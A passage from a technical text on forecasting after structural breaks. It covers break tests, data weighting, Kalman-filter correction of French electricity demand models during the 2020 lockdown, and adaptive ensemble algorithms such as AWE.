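After the smallest break, optimal weights with estimated inputs did worse than ignoring the break. After the largest, they removed two thirds of the error, but so did using only post-break data. They did not improve much on discarding the old data at any break size.

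The date of a large break is fairly easy to find, because each new observation lies far from the old pattern. Its size is harder to estimate, because the estimated jump is at least as noisy as the average of the new data, as in the bus example. With five observations after the break, the standard error of that average is 0.45 standard deviations of the noise, nearly as large as the smallest break in the table. More old data cannot reduce this error. Pesaran and Pick note that once the post-break sample is long enough to estimate the size well, knowing it may no longer matter much, because the new data are enough on their own.

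The robust weights in the table do not depend on the date or size of the break. Pesaran and colleagues derived them by averaging the optimal weights over all possible break dates. The weights rise smoothly towards the latest observation, which in a sample of 100 gets more than four times the average weight. If the forecaster knows that the break happened in the last quarter of the sample, the relative error after a break of one standard deviation falls from 0.87 to 0.80, lower than for any other usable method in the table.

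Pesaran and colleagues justify leaving out the size of the break with a calculation for long series, where the weights depend mainly on its date. The calculation assumes that the post-break sample grows along with the whole series. With four counts after the metro opening, the best weight on the new average is 0.5 for a jump of 5 passengers and 0.94 for a jump of 20, so the size matters a lot. The robust weights are a reasonable compromise for small breaks but keep far too much old data after a large one.

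The methods differ in what the forecaster has to know:

| Method | Date of the break | Size of the break |
|---|---|---|
| Post-break data | Needed | Not needed |
| Trade-off method | Needed | Needed |
| Cross-validated window | Optional | Not needed |
| Average over windows | Optional | Not needed |
| Optimal weights | Needed | Needed |
| Robust weights | A range is enough | Not needed |

Pesaran and colleagues compared forecasts of economic growth in nine industrial countries. They found that forecasts relying on estimated break dates did poorly, while those using robust or exponentially shrinking weights were much more accurate than those using equal weights.

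### Testing whether a break matters for the forecast

A forecaster could also use all the data by default and drop the old part only if a test justifies it. The usual tests for a break are poorly suited to this because they are designed to detect any change, including one that may be too small to act on. Boot and Pick (2019), in *Does modeling a structural break improve forecast accuracy?*, devised a test of whether the break is large enough that forecasts from post-break data are more accurate than forecasts from the full sample.

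Suppose a forecaster knows the date of a possible break. She fits the regression separately to the data before and after that date, takes the difference between the two forecasts for the next period, divides it by its standard error and squares the result. Large values point to a break. The usual approach and Boot and Pick's can both use this statistic, but they compare it with different thresholds.

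If there was no break, the difference divided by its standard error is a standard normal variable Z. Its square exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time, because Z lies outside ±1.96 only 5% of the time. Boot and Pick start from a break that makes the two forecasts equally accurate. For an average with m old and n new observations, the full sample and the post-break data have the same error when

D² = s²(1/m + 1/n)

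The right-hand side is the squared standard error of the measured jump, so the forecasts are equally good when the true jump is exactly one standard error. With a long history, this is the crossing point in the late-evening bus example, where D² = s²/n. At that point the statistic is (Z + 1)², which exceeds 7.00 only 5% of the time. This is because the square root of 7.00 is 2.65, Z + 1 exceeds 2.65 with a probability of 5%, and it almost never falls below −2.65.

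After four days, the measured jump in the bus counts has a standard error of 5 passengers. The usual test signals a break if the measured jump is at least 9.8 passengers, and Boot and Pick's test if it is at least 13.2. The true jump is 5, so both tests would probably miss it. The usual test has an even chance of detecting the jump after about 15 days, and Boot and Pick's after about 28. By day 28, the old average has an excess error of 25 and the new one 3.6. The higher threshold makes the forecaster less likely to switch because of noise, but a test that finds no break is weak evidence that the old data are better.

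The thresholds rise further when the forecaster doesn't know the date of the break. She then computes the statistic for every candidate date and takes the largest, which is more likely to be high by chance. An error in the estimated date also makes the post-break forecast worse, so the break has to be larger to be worth modelling. Boot and Pick found by simulation that modelling the break and ignoring it give equally accurate forecasts when the break is 1.2 standard errors in size and comes after 85% of the sample, or three standard errors and comes after 15%. Their 5% thresholds for these cases are 11.4 and 23.7 respectively. The usual test for an unknown date, which Andrews published in 1993, has a threshold of 8.85 wherever the break lies.

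### Evidence from 130 American series

Boot and Pick applied both tests to 130 monthly US economic and financial series, including output, employment, prices and interest rates. They forecast each series one month ahead from July 1970 to October 2015, using its own past values and a moving window of 120 months. They tested for a break in the regression constant. If a test detected one, they forecast using only the post-break data, and otherwise they used the whole window.

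| | One past value | Six past values |
|---|---|---|
| Windows with a break, Andrews's test | 21.9% | 11.4% |
| Windows with a break, Boot and Pick's test | 10.2% | 3.7% |
| Reduction in squared error from using Boot and Pick's test | 5.2% | 7.1% |

The usual test indicated two to three times as many breaks as mattered for forecasting. The error figures cover only forecasts for which at least one of the tests detected a break. The improvement was largest for interest rates (12%) and exchange rates (15%), and smallest for consumption and orders in the simpler regression (2%).

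Boot and Pick also tried a combined forecast that weights the full-sample forecast by 1/(1 + W) and the post-break forecast by W/(1 + W), where W is the test statistic. With their test, the combination did no better than post-break data alone, because the forecaster uses it only after the statistic has passed a high threshold, when nearly all the weight is on the post-break forecast. With Andrews's test, the combination lowered the error by just under 2%.

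Boot and Pick report errors relative to forecasts based on Andrews's test, not relative to forecasts that ignore all breaks. The figures show that acting on fewer breaks improves the forecasts, but they don't show how much acting on the remaining ones helps. A ten-year moving window also limits the harm from ignoring a break, because old data drop out automatically.

Averages over 45 years can hide what happens just after a large break. Suppose a cautious rule lowers the squared error by 5% in most months but doubles it in the twelve months after one severe break. Over the 544 months from July 1970 to October 2015, its average error would still be 2.7% lower, but it would be the wrong rule for someone who needed good forecasts in those twelve months. In Boot and Pick's results, Andrews's test signalled many more breaks than theirs from 1985 onwards, but the two tests found about as many breaks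 in the windows ending around 2009, after the financial crisis, which suggests that the case for ignoring breaks is weakest in a crisis.

The test also helps little in the first months after a break. It considers only break dates with at least 15% of the window on either side, which is 18 months in a 120-month window. If a break is less than 18 months old, the test can at best detect it but date it too early, so the "post-break" data include observations from before the break.

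### Windows for financial risk

The methods so far forecast the average outcome. Banks also forecast value-at-risk, the loss that a portfolio exceeds on only a small share of days, such as 5%. Banking rules require at least 250 daily losses, of which only about 12 would exceed that level. A short window therefore gives very unsteady forecasts, while a long one may still reflect calm markets when a crisis begins.

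Li and colleagues' method keeps the longest window of past data whose forecast does not fit recent data significantly worse than forecasts from shorter windows. Like averaging over windows, it doesn't require knowing when a break happened or how large it was. Li and colleagues tested it on simulated series of 2,000 losses, forecasting the 95% value-at-risk from the 501st observation onwards. The table gives the average squared distance between the forecast and the true value over 1,000 runs.

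| Simulated change | Adaptive window | Fixed, 250 | Fixed, 500 | All data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One jump in the average | 0.019 | 0.028 | 0.050 | 0.125 |
| Two jumps in the average | 0.059 | 0.156 | 0.303 | 0.503 |
| Two jumps, with changes in the noise | 0.043 | 0.059 | 0.102 | 0.287 |

The adaptive window was best in all three cases, but the jumps were easy to detect. In the first case the average rose by two standard deviations of the noise. Dropping the old data also worked better for breaks of that size in simulations by Pesaran and colleagues. The results provide little evidence about breaks of half a standard deviation, where choosing a window is hardest.

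An earlier rule by Huang and Wang compares windows in the same way but takes its thresholds from a formula with preset constants. In the case with two jumps in the average, its error was 0.373, more than twice that of a fixed window of 250. Li and colleagues avoid the constants by resampling, and they set the threshold so that each comparison wrongly rejects a good window about 10% of the time. A window has to pass a comparison with every shorter one, so the overall chance of rejecting a good window is higher. With ten independent comparisons, it would be 65%. The comparisons overlap, so the true figure is lower, but the method probably still discards some useful data in calm periods.

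### Learning the weights from recent errors

Forecasters can use machine learning to decide how much weight to give past data. They divide the history into segments, such as years, and give each segment one weight. They then search for the weights that, when used to train a model, give the smallest errors on the latest observations. They don't have to say when the process broke or by how much. If an old year resembles the present, its weight rises, even if more recent years look quite different.

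Weighting past segments can shorten the cold start because there are fewer weights than coefficients to estimate. A regression with 20 coefficients, fitted only to 25 new observations, has an excess error of 5s² by the formula for the simplest case. If the history consists of four long segments whose inputs follow the same distribution, weighting them amounts to averaging their coefficients, so the forecaster has only four weights to learn. If some mixture of the four old relations matches the new one, the same formula gives an excess error of 0.2s². Otherwise, the mismatch remains as a bias that more data cannot remove.

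When a forecaster is estimating a single average, weighting the old segments gains nothing unless she restricts the weights. If the old segments had averages of 60 and 70 passengers, unrestricted weights could produce any forecast, and the best fit to four new counts would be their mean. If she requires the weights to be positive and add up to 1, the forecast must lie between 60 and 70, so it can't reach the new level of 55. She can allow for a new level by adding the post-shift data as a separate segment, but then she needs to hold some of that data back to judge the weights, as in cross-validation. For a neural network, each new set of segment weights also requires at least a partial training run.

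## French electricity demand in the 2020 lockdown: correcting an old model

After a break, a forecaster can fit a new regression on selected past observations, or keep the old model whole and use the new observations only to correct it. French electricity forecasters had reason to try the second approach in March 2020, when a lockdown changed the country's demand within days.

Grid operators must match production to consumption at every moment and can store little electricity, so they depend on demand forecasts. In *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020) studied a model of the type that Électricité de France (EDF), the country's main supplier, uses as its leading forecasting tool. They fitted it to data from January 2012 to August 2019. Between September 2019 and 15 March 2020, its average error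 was 1.39%. During lockdown, nonessential businesses closed, total demand dropped, and the daily pattern on weekdays came to resemble a Saturday's. In the first month, from 16 March to 15 April, the average error was 4.83%, large enough that experts had to correct forecasts by hand.

### Ten multipliers on frozen curves

The model is additive, which means that it adds up separate effects of its inputs:

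demand = constant + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + noise

The model's inputs include the type of day, the time of year, the temperature now and over recent days (buildings cool slowly), and demand one day and one week earlier. It treats some effects as linear and others as smooth curves. Each curve is a sum of simple functions with their own coefficients, and the fitting procedure penalises sharp bends. Obst and colleagues fitted 48 separate models, one for each half-hour of the day, so each model got only one new observation per day during the lockdown.

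Refitting all the curves to those days would be hopeless. Three weeks of spring weather contain no information about how demand responds to a January frost. The researchers therefore froze the curves and put an adjustable multiplier θ on each effect:

forecast = θ₀ + θ₁f₁(x₁) + … + θ₉f₉(x₉)

This leaves ten numbers to learn, which takes far fewer observations than learning every coefficient of every curve. These ten numbers can still capture much of the lockdown's effect. A lower constant reduces predicted demand overall, and a smaller multiplier on the type of day makes weekdays and weekends more alike. Because each half-hour has its own multipliers, the predicted morning peak can shrink while night demand stays the same. But a multiplier can't change the shape of a curve. If people at home began heating on milder days, a multiplier could strengthen the response to cold but not change the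 temperature where it starts.

Ten numbers are still too many to estimate from lockdown days alone. By the earlier formula for regressions, the excess error would be 10s² after twelve days and still half of s² after 31. A usable method therefore has to start from the old multipliers and move them only as far as the new data justify. The simplest method Obst and colleagues tried refits the multipliers every day by least squares, giving each observation a weight that shrinks exponentially with its age.

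### The Kalman filter

The Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kalman published in 1960, also keeps track of how uncertain the multipliers are. It assumes that demand equals the forecast plus noise with variance s², and that the multipliers take a small random step each day. A matrix Q describes the typical size of these steps, and another matrix P describes the current uncertainty about the multipliers. Write f for the list of effects on a given day and fᵀ for the same list as a row. After each observation, the filter makes two updates:

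θ ← θ + K · (actual demand − forecast), with K = Pf/(fᵀPf + s²)

P ← P − KfᵀP + Q

The gain K determines how much the latest error changes the multipliers. It is large when P is large compared with the noise. Each observation reduces P, and Q adds a little uncertainty back.

With a single average, all these quantities are plain numbers. On the late-evening bus, s² is 100. After 1,000 days with a constant average of 60 passengers and Q at zero, P has fallen to 0.1 and K to 0.001. When the metro opens and the true average drops to 55, the filter corrects only a thousandth of each error, and after sixteen counts it has closed less than 2% of the gap. The table shows the gain on later counts if the forecaster adds 25, the square of the jump, to P on the day of the opening, and if she adds 100 instead.

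| New count | Nothing added to P | 25 added | 100 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.001 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 2nd | 0.001 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 4th | 0.001 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| 16th | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

The filter learns quickly at first and then settles on its own, because each count lowers P again. With 25 added to P, the total weight on the new counts always equals the new average's weight in the best blend of the old and new averages.

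If Q is not zero, the gain settles above zero, so the weight on each past count shrinks by a constant percentage a day.

Obst and colleagues tried a static filter, with Q at zero, and a dynamic one, with the Q that made the training data most likely. For the dynamic filter, they allowed 31 values for each of the ten multipliers, which makes about 8 × 10¹⁴ combinations. They searched by changing one value at a time, which took fewer than 10,000 trials. They also tested a version of each filter in which they raised the uncertainty once, at the start of the lockdown, by adding s² to the variance of every multiplier. They made s² large to avoid assuming anything about the size of the shift.

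Adding s² is equivalent to adding 100 in the bus example, and it gives the old value of each multiplier roughly the weight of a single new observation. For the bus, the excess error would be 31 after one day, 17 after four and 5.6 after sixteen, compared with 20, 12.5 and 5 for the best blend. But after a large shift, adding too much uncertainty is much safer than adding too little. If the bus had lost 20 passengers, the excess error after four days would be 32 with 100 added and 106 with 25 added.

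### Fine-tuning and Italy's head start

Obst and colleagues also tried adjusting all the model's coefficients by fine-tuning, a method common with neural networks. Each day they started from the old coefficients and took 50 to 100 small steps, each in the direction that most reduced the squared error on the lockdown data.

Limiting the number of steps keeps the model close to the old one in directions where the new data contain little information. Each step closes a fixed share of the remaining gap between the model's coefficients and those that best fit the new data, and this share is larger in directions where the inputs vary more. If a step closes 40% of the gap in the direction where the inputs vary most, it closes only 0.04% in a direction where their squared variation is a thousand times smaller. After 50 steps, the model has closed almost all of the gap in the first direction and 2%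 of it in the second.

In the evening model the researchers examined, only the coefficients on earlier demand changed noticeably. The old model was fitted to data in which demand rose sharply from Sunday to Monday. In lockdown the days were nearly alike, so the coefficient linking Monday's demand to Sunday's fell, while the one linking Saturday's to Friday's rose.

Fine-tuning and the Kalman filter are closely related. *Adaptive Probabilistic Forecasting of Electricity (Net-)Load* (de Vilmarest, Browell and colleagues, 2023) points out that each Kalman update is also a step that reduces the squared error, with a step size that depends on P and s². The filter adjusts the step size as its uncertainty changes, whereas fine-tuning follows a fixed procedure.

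Neither method can help on the first morning, when no French lockdown data exist. But Italy had gone into lockdown on 9 March, a week before France. Obst and colleagues built a similar model for Italy, fine-tuned it on Italian data from 28 February onwards, and recorded how much each coefficient changed. They multiplied these changes by the ratio of French to Italian demand and added the results to the French coefficients. They did not adjust the time-of-year effect because it is specific to each country.

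On 16 and 17 March, the typical error was 1,984 MW with the Italian correction, compared with 2,674 MW for the dynamic filter with raised uncertainty and 3,005 MW for the frozen model. The advantage didn't last, because the correction kept following Italian demand, which recovered sooner than French demand.

### Errors before and during the lockdown

The table gives average percentage errors. Several methods make sense only from the lockdown onwards, so they have no figure for the earlier period.

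| Method | Sept 2019 to 15 March | 16 March to 15 April | 16 April to 7 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| Exponential weights | 1.26% | 3.94% | 1.97% |
| Static filter | 1.38% | 4.81% | 2.85% |
| Static filter, uncertainty raised | – | 2.79% | 1.59% |
| Dynamic filter | 1.26% | 3.66% | 1.89% |
| Dynamic filter, uncertainty raised | – | 2.73% | 1.62% |
| Fine-tuned | – | 2.78% | 1.80% |
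| Italian correction | – | 4.11% | 6.09% |
| Italian correction, then fine-tuned | – | 2.81% | 1.72% |

The static filter barely adapted in the first month because it gave the new days the same weight as about 3,000 earlier ones. Raising the uncertainty on the right date cut its error from 4.81% to 2.79%. The dynamic filter reacted without any information about the lockdown, but raising the uncertainty still cut its error from 3.66% to 2.73%.

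With the uncertainty raised, the static and dynamic filters and fine-tuning had nearly the same error in the first month, although they adjust different numbers of coefficients. Starting from the Italian correction affected fine-tuning for a few days, until the French data outweighed it, but made hardly any difference over the month. Even the best of these methods had about twice its usual error that month, so correcting an old model shortens the cold start but doesn't remove it.

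The comparison includes no additive model trained only on lockdown days, which Obst and colleagues considered inadvisable with so few observations. The closest alternative to using the old curves is an ARIMA model, which predicts demand from its own recent values. Its error was 4.10% before the lockdown and 5.44% in the first month of lockdown, when the frozen model's error was lower. Recent demand alone predicts poorly even in normal times because it leaves out the weather.

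### Weighting forecasters by their recent record

Online aggregation forecasts with a weighted average of several corrected models and updates the weights after every observation. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. ML-Poly, the algorithm that Obst and colleagues used, gives more weight to models that would have improved the average in the past. It uses past errors to set how fast the weights change, so there is nothing to tune.

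Six forecasters were available before the lockdown, and six more joined on the day it began. Each new one started with a weight of 1/12, and the original six shared the remaining half in proportion to their earlier weights. The new forecasters therefore influenced the forecast immediately, before they had a track record.

One of them was deliberately crude and used the frozen model but treated every day as a Saturday. It did badly on its own, with an error of 6.09% in the first month. Yet adding it to the average cut the average's first-month error from 3.01% to 2.54%, lower than that of any single method.

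It helped because its errors went in the opposite direction from those of the other forecasters, which all predicted too much demand at the beginning of the lockdown. No average of their forecasts could correct this with weights that are positive and add up to 1. If actual demand is 50 GW and they predict 52 and 53, adding a third forecaster that predicts 47 makes it possible to reach 50, for example with a weight of 0.4 on the 47 and 0.6 on the 52. A forecaster's value to an average therefore depends on both the size of its errors and how they differ from the others'.

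Once the other methods had adapted, there was less bias to cancel. In the second period, including the Saturday forecaster slightly increased the average's error, from 1.44% to 1.49%. Without it, the average did worse than the best single method in the first month but better in the second.

The Saturday forecaster also needs no lockdown data, because it replaces the missing observations with earlier ones from similar conditions, however old they are. *Improving Load Forecast in Energy Markets During COVID-19* (2021) proposes the same approach for New York, using demand from weekends before the state's stay-at-home order of 22 March 2020 to imitate demand after it.

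### Hindsight and a single episode

The problem in the French study was easier than usual because Obst and colleagues supplied the date of the shift by hand. This is realistic for a lockdown, which the government announces, but most shifts come without an announcement. Without a known date, a forecaster would need a shift detector and would raise the uncertainty only after it detected a change. The dynamic filter's 3.66% is then the better guide to the first month.

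The researchers also used observed temperatures in place of weather forecasts. The comparison between methods is fair because each received the same data, but the errors would be larger in practice. Weather errors can also cause a filter to adjust wrongly, because it can't separate a demand error caused by changed habits from one caused by a day that was colder than forecast.

They also put the methods together after seeing the lockdown, when they could already see in the data that lockdown demand resembled Saturday demand and that France was similar to Italy. The study covers one shift in one country, and the 48 half-hourly models all went through the same 84 days, so a method that happened to suit this shift would look good in most of them.

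### The post-COVID forecasting competition

Entrants in a competition in early 2021 lacked some of these advantages. They had to forecast hourly demand in an undisclosed location that used 1.1 GW on average, about as much as a million people use. Each day from 18 January to 16 February, they received data up to 8 a.m. and forecast demand for the whole next day. Their weather forecasts were poor, with an average temperature error of 3.0 °C.

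de Vilmarest and Goude (2021), in *State-Space Models Win the IEEE DataPort Competition*, describe the winning entry. They first corrected the weather forecasts using their recent errors, which cut the temperature error to 1.7 °C. They then applied Kalman filters to several kinds of model. In a small neural network, they froze everything except the last layer, so the filter again had only a few numbers to adjust. The table gives average errors in megawatts over the 30 days of the competition, after a correction for the latest available errors.

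| Adjustment | Linear regression | Additive model | Small neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen since January 2020 | 22.8 | 22.7 | 16.7 |
| Static filter | 15.7 | 17.0 | 22.9 |
| Static filter, uncertainty raised on 1 March 2020 | 14.4 | 28.4 | 35.4 |
| Dynamic filter, Q from data before 2020 | 14.9 | 15.3 | 13.0 |
| The same, uncertainty raised on 1 March 2020 | 13.6 | 14.3 | 12.3 |
| Dynamic filter, Q from 2020 data | 11.2 | 12.4 | 12.4 |
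| VIKING | 11.5 | 12.7 | 12.5 |

Raising the static filter's uncertainty, which had worked well in France, made the additive model worse than leaving it frozen. This is probably because a static filter gives equal weight to every day after the increase. By January 2021 its estimates averaged over lockdown, summer and autumn, although demand was still changing. A single increase suits a process that changes abruptly once and then stays stable. The filter with a Q from 2020 kept adapting quickly, and it did best for the linear regression and the additive model. de Vilmarest and Goude caution that it had not been the best choice on data from before the competition.

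*Viking* (2021), by de Vilmarest and Wintenberger, extends the Kalman filter so that Q does not have to be chosen in advance. The filter also estimates the variances, which may drift over time. When the errors suggest that the multipliers are moving faster, it raises its uncertainty. In the competition, VIKING did nearly as well as the best fixed Q without being given a date. Random forests retrained daily on all available data had an average error of 15.0 MW, so the filtered models also beat frequent retraining here.

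The winning forecasts combined many such models through online aggregation and had an average error of 10.84 MW, about 1% of average demand. During the competition, de Vilmarest and Goude kept changing the method in response to the last few days or weeks of errors. On 8 February, for instance, they relied on a single forecaster because it had been by far the best over the previous week. If they had kept their first strategy throughout, the error would have been 10.51 MW. A week provides too little data to show which forecaster is best, just as it provides too little to fit a new model.

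The third-placed entry, described in Ziel's *Smoothed Bernstein Online Aggregation for Day-Ahead Electricity Demand Forecasting* (2021), combined models with different memory lengths. Ziel fitted each type of model to eight windows of between 28 and 1,123 days and weighted the forecasts by their recent performance. For the forecast of 1 February, the selection procedure kept five models, of which two used about three years of data, one about seven months and another less than three months. On the validation data, the combination's error was about 10% lower than that of the best single model. The equal-weight average over windows that Pesaran and Pick studied also mixes long and short memories, but Ziel's weights respond to recent errors. The organisers' tests found no significant difference between the top three entries, so the results are better evidence for adaptive combinations in general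 than for the Kalman filter.

### Other places and a second French shock

The filter also worked elsewhere without being given the date of the change. De Vilmarest, Browell and colleagues applied the additive model to 14 British regions and seven American cities. The table gives the typical error divided by the error from always forecasting the period's average. The British figures are for demand minus local wind and solar production.

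| Method | Britain, 2019 | Britain, 2020 | Britain, 2021 | US cities, 2020 | US cities, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 0.356 | 0.485 | 0.635 | 0.407 | 0.666 |
| Refitted daily to all data | 0.338 | 0.370 | 0.377 | 0.223 | 0.214 |
| Dynamic Kalman filter | 0.324 | 0.328 | 0.332 | 0.194 | 0.198 |

Refitting every day recovered most of the loss, but the filter did better and took less computing time per day. Its advantage was larger in Britain during the pandemic than in 2019, as one would expect if old data made the refitted model slower to adapt. The yearly averages don't isolate the first weeks after the lockdowns.

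French demand changed abruptly again in the winter of 2022–23, when high energy prices pushed it 10% below its historical trend. *Forecasting time series with constraints* (Doumèche, Bach and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on the six months from September 2022. The ordinary additive model had an average error of 3.5%, the static filter 3.1%, the dynamic filter 1.9% and VIKING 1.8%. Random forests did no better than the ordinary additive model.

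Doumèche and colleagues' own method reached an error of 1.5%. It also puts multipliers on frozen effects, but makes each one a smooth function of time and finds the best fit directly. To decide how fast the multipliers could change, they used the errors from the first lockdown in spring 2020. That shift had a different cause, but it was a better guide than the calm months just before the crisis. They also reran the 2021 competition and got an error of 9.9 MW, compared with 10.9 MW for the winning team, though they did not have to forecast live.

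### Choosing how fast to learn

All these results depend heavily on Q. *AutoML Algorithms for Online Generalized Additive Model Selection* (2025) chooses Q by automatic search, along with the formula of the additive model. Another solution is to let the filter change how fast it adapts. Abélès, de Vilmarest and Wintenberger (2024), in *Adaptive time series forecasting with markovian variance switching*, estimated a slow Q from French data for 2012 to 2019 and a fast one from 2020. Their filter mixes the two according to which has recently predicted better.

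Over the first ten half-hours of each day in 2021 and 2022, the typical error averaged 883 MW with the slow Q, 872 MW with the fast Q and 834 MW with the switching filter. A fixed Q halfway between the two gave 844 MW, so most of the switching filter's gain came from avoiding the extremes. Switching should help more just after a shift, but the test period began nine months after the first lockdown, and the fast Q already reflected data from 2020.

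In *Combining Weather Forecast Aggregation and State-Space Models*, de Vilmarest, Dumas and Thorey (2026) ran the adaptive additive model on three real weather forecasts for France. With a single weather forecast, the typical error one day ahead in 2024 was between 1,000 and 1,072 MW. A plain average of the three resulting demand forecasts had an error of 957 MW, and more elaborate weights did no better that year. Combining forecasts thus reduces the effect of weather errors, but the experiment doesn't show how those errors affect learning just after a shift.

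Another way to handle a shortage of data is to use a large model trained in advance on many other series. Drobac, Brégère and colleagues (2026) tested one such model, Chronos-2, in *Encoding Time Series Dynamics with Sliding-Window Signatures for Online Forecasting*, without training it on French data. They forecast French demand two days ahead from January 2024 to June 2026, again with observed temperatures. Chronos-2 had an average error of 2.45%, worse than the 2.16% of a frozen additive model. Correcting the additive model with a Kalman filter lowered its error to 1.85%, so correction helped even without a lockdown.

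The researchers' own method, SigAdapt, had the lowest error, 1.66%. It summarises the recent paths of temperature and demand over windows of 2 to 168 days, corrects the weights of these summaries with Kalman filters and combines the windows through online aggregation. Removing either the filter or the aggregation raised the typical error by about 8%. The researchers also stopped the filter from learning on public holidays and the working days between them and weekends. Errors on those days don't reflect normal demand, and a filter that learns quickly would let them distort its forecasts for the following week.

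## Weighting models of different ages: the AWE algorithm

The French researchers knew the date of the lockdown. A forecaster who doesn't know when the process last changed can keep several models that started learning at different dates and rely on those that have predicted best recently. The best model is usually one that started soon after the shift.

If she starts a new model every day, one of them will always date from the day of the shift, but after 1,024 days she will be training 1,024 models. In *Adapting to Online Distribution Shifts in Deep Learning*, Baby, Han and colleagues (2025) propose an algorithm called AWE ("accuracy weighted ensemble") that needs at most about 30. It works with any neural network and any method of updating it (the "base learner"). Unlike DriftSurf, which starts its second model only after an alarm, AWE needs no shift detector.

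The data arrive in rounds, such as a day's mail. In each round, AWE predicts the outcomes and then receives the true labels. It holds back some of the labeled data for testing and trains every model in its pool on the rest.

### Which models stay in the pool

Let T be the number of rounds, a power of two. AWE divides them into blocks of d rounds, once for each length d = T, T/2, T/4, ..., 2. It also starts a longer interval of 2d rounds in the middle of each block. Each block and each longer interval has its own model, which starts when it begins, trains on every round in it and leaves the pool when it ends. The table shows which ones contain round 9 when T is 16. Some of them would run past round 16, which is the last round.

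| Block length d | Block | Longer intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1–16 | 9–40 |
| 8 | 9–16 | 5–20 |
| 4 | 9–12 | 3–10, 7–14 |
| 2 | 9–10 | 6–9, 8–11 |

Models that start in the same round learn the same things, so these ten intervals give seven different models, which started in rounds 1, 3, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The model from round 9 has no data yet.

Under these formulas, a model that starts after x completed rounds stays in the pool for 4h rounds, where h is the largest power of two that divides x. The model that starts after four rounds stays for 16, the next for 4 and the one after that for 8. The model from round 1 stays throughout. The pool therefore contains many models that started recently and few that started long ago. At most three intervals of each scale contain any given round, which gives the limit of 30 for 1,024 rounds.

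### The share of post-shift data that some model has seen

Suppose the process changed at the start of round 4. By the start of round 9, five rounds of post-shift data are available. The model started in round 3 has trained on all five, but also on one round of old data. The model started in round 5 has trained only on new data and has seen four of the five rounds. Baby and colleagues prove that, whenever the last shift happened, the pool contains a model that has trained only on post-shift data and has seen at least a quarter of it.

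The intervals guarantee that some model in the pool started after the shift and has seen more than half of the rounds since. Suppose D rounds have passed since the shift, with D at least 2, and let h be the smallest power of two above D/4. Then h is at most D/2. One of the first h possible starting points after the shift is a multiple of h, and a model that started there stays for at least 4h rounds. Since 4h is more than D, the model is still in the pool, and it has missed fewer than D/2 rounds. With T = 16, the lowest share is two thirds, which occurs, for example, at the start of round 11 if the shift came at the start of round 2.

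Halving the data roughly doubles the estimation error of a linear model and increases it by about 40% for a flexible model whose error falls as 1/√n.

The longer intervals matter because blocks alone can leave the models in the pool with almost no useful data. *Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (Daniely, Gonen and Shalev-Shwartz, 2015) presents SAOL, an algorithm that uses only blocks. A block of length 2ᵏ starts at every multiple of 2ᵏ, so the blocks that contain round 9 are 9–9, 8–9, 8–11 and 8–15. Baby and colleagues use this as a counterexample. If the shift came at the start of round 2, seven rounds of post-shift data are available at the start of round 9. No model in SAOL's pool has trained on more than one of those rounds, while AWE's model from round 3 has trained on six. In round 8 SAOL has no trained model at all, because all four of its blocks begin in that round. The same happens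 whenever the round number is a power of two, even if the process never changes.

SAOL also learns slowly which model is best. After each round, it multiplies each model's weight by 1 + ηr, where r is SAOL's loss minus the model's. For a model with a block of length L, η is the smaller of 1/√L and 1/2. SAOL then picks one model at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights. If a model with a block of eight rounds has an error rate ten percentage points below SAOL's in every round, its weight rises by 3.5% a round, or about 28% by its last round. The number of labels in each round doesn't affect this rise.

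Daniely and colleagues prove that over any stretch of L rounds, SAOL's total loss exceeds that of the best fixed strategy by at most 40 · log(s + 1) · √L plus a term that depends on the base learner, where s is the last round of the stretch. The loss in a round is at most 1, so the bound is informative only if it is smaller than L, which requires at least about 250,000 rounds. SAOL may do much better than the bound in practice, but the guarantee is uninformative about the first weeks after a shift.

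They also prove that no algorithm can give this kind of guarantee if it observes only the loss of the decision it made. A lender who sees repayments only from approved applicants has a similar problem.

### Judging models on a few recent labels

To choose between its models, AWE has to estimate how accurate each one is now. The most relevant labels come from the last few rounds, and there are few of them, so judging models is itself a cold-start problem. Suppose the mail filter holds out 100 of its 1,000 daily messages for testing, and two models would classify 90% and 88% of current mail correctly. If their mistakes are unrelated, the worse model scores higher on one day's held-out messages about a third of the time. With eight days of messages, this falls to about 10%. But if the spammers changed their wording four days ago, half of those messages are from before the change, and the score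 favours models that are good at recognising the old spam.

AWE therefore looks further back only while a model's accuracy appears stable:

1. It computes the model's accuracy on the held-out labels of the last r rounds, starting with r = 1.
2. It computes the accuracy on the last 2r rounds.
3. If the two differ by no more than a threshold, it doubles r and repeats step 2. Otherwise it uses the accuracy over r rounds.

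Suppose a model's accuracy is 89% over the last day, 90% over two days, 89% over four and 79% over eight. The ten-point drop suggests that the earlier four days came from a different process. AWE then uses the four-day estimate of 89%, which is based on 400 messages instead of the last day's 100 and has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points instead of 3.1.

With the published threshold, however, the window would not stop at four days. The threshold is 4S, with

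S = √(ln(T/δ)/n) + √(20 ln T/n)

where n is the number of held-out labels in the last r rounds and δ is the accepted probability of failure. For T = 16 and δ = 0.05, this is about 39/√n. Two accuracies can't differ by more than 1, so the window can't stop growing until it contains more than 1,550 labels, and detecting a difference of ten points takes about 155,000. The constants come from a worst-case proof. A forecaster with a few hundred labels per round would need a much lower threshold, such as a few standard errors, and would give up the guarantee.

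AWE is guaranteed to choose a model nearly as accurate as the best one in the pool. If the process has not changed for r rounds, each with m held-out labels, the gap in accuracy is at most about 1/√(mr), ignoring logarithmic factors. Quadrupling the number of rounds since the shift halves this bound.

### Mazzetto and Upfal's window

AWE takes its doubling test from *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (Mazzetto and Upfal, 2023), which used the test to choose training data. Earlier methods needed to know in advance how far the process could move in each step. If the process moves eight times more slowly, the best window is four times as long and the error bound is half as large. Mazzetto and Upfal showed how to come close to the best window without knowing this limit.

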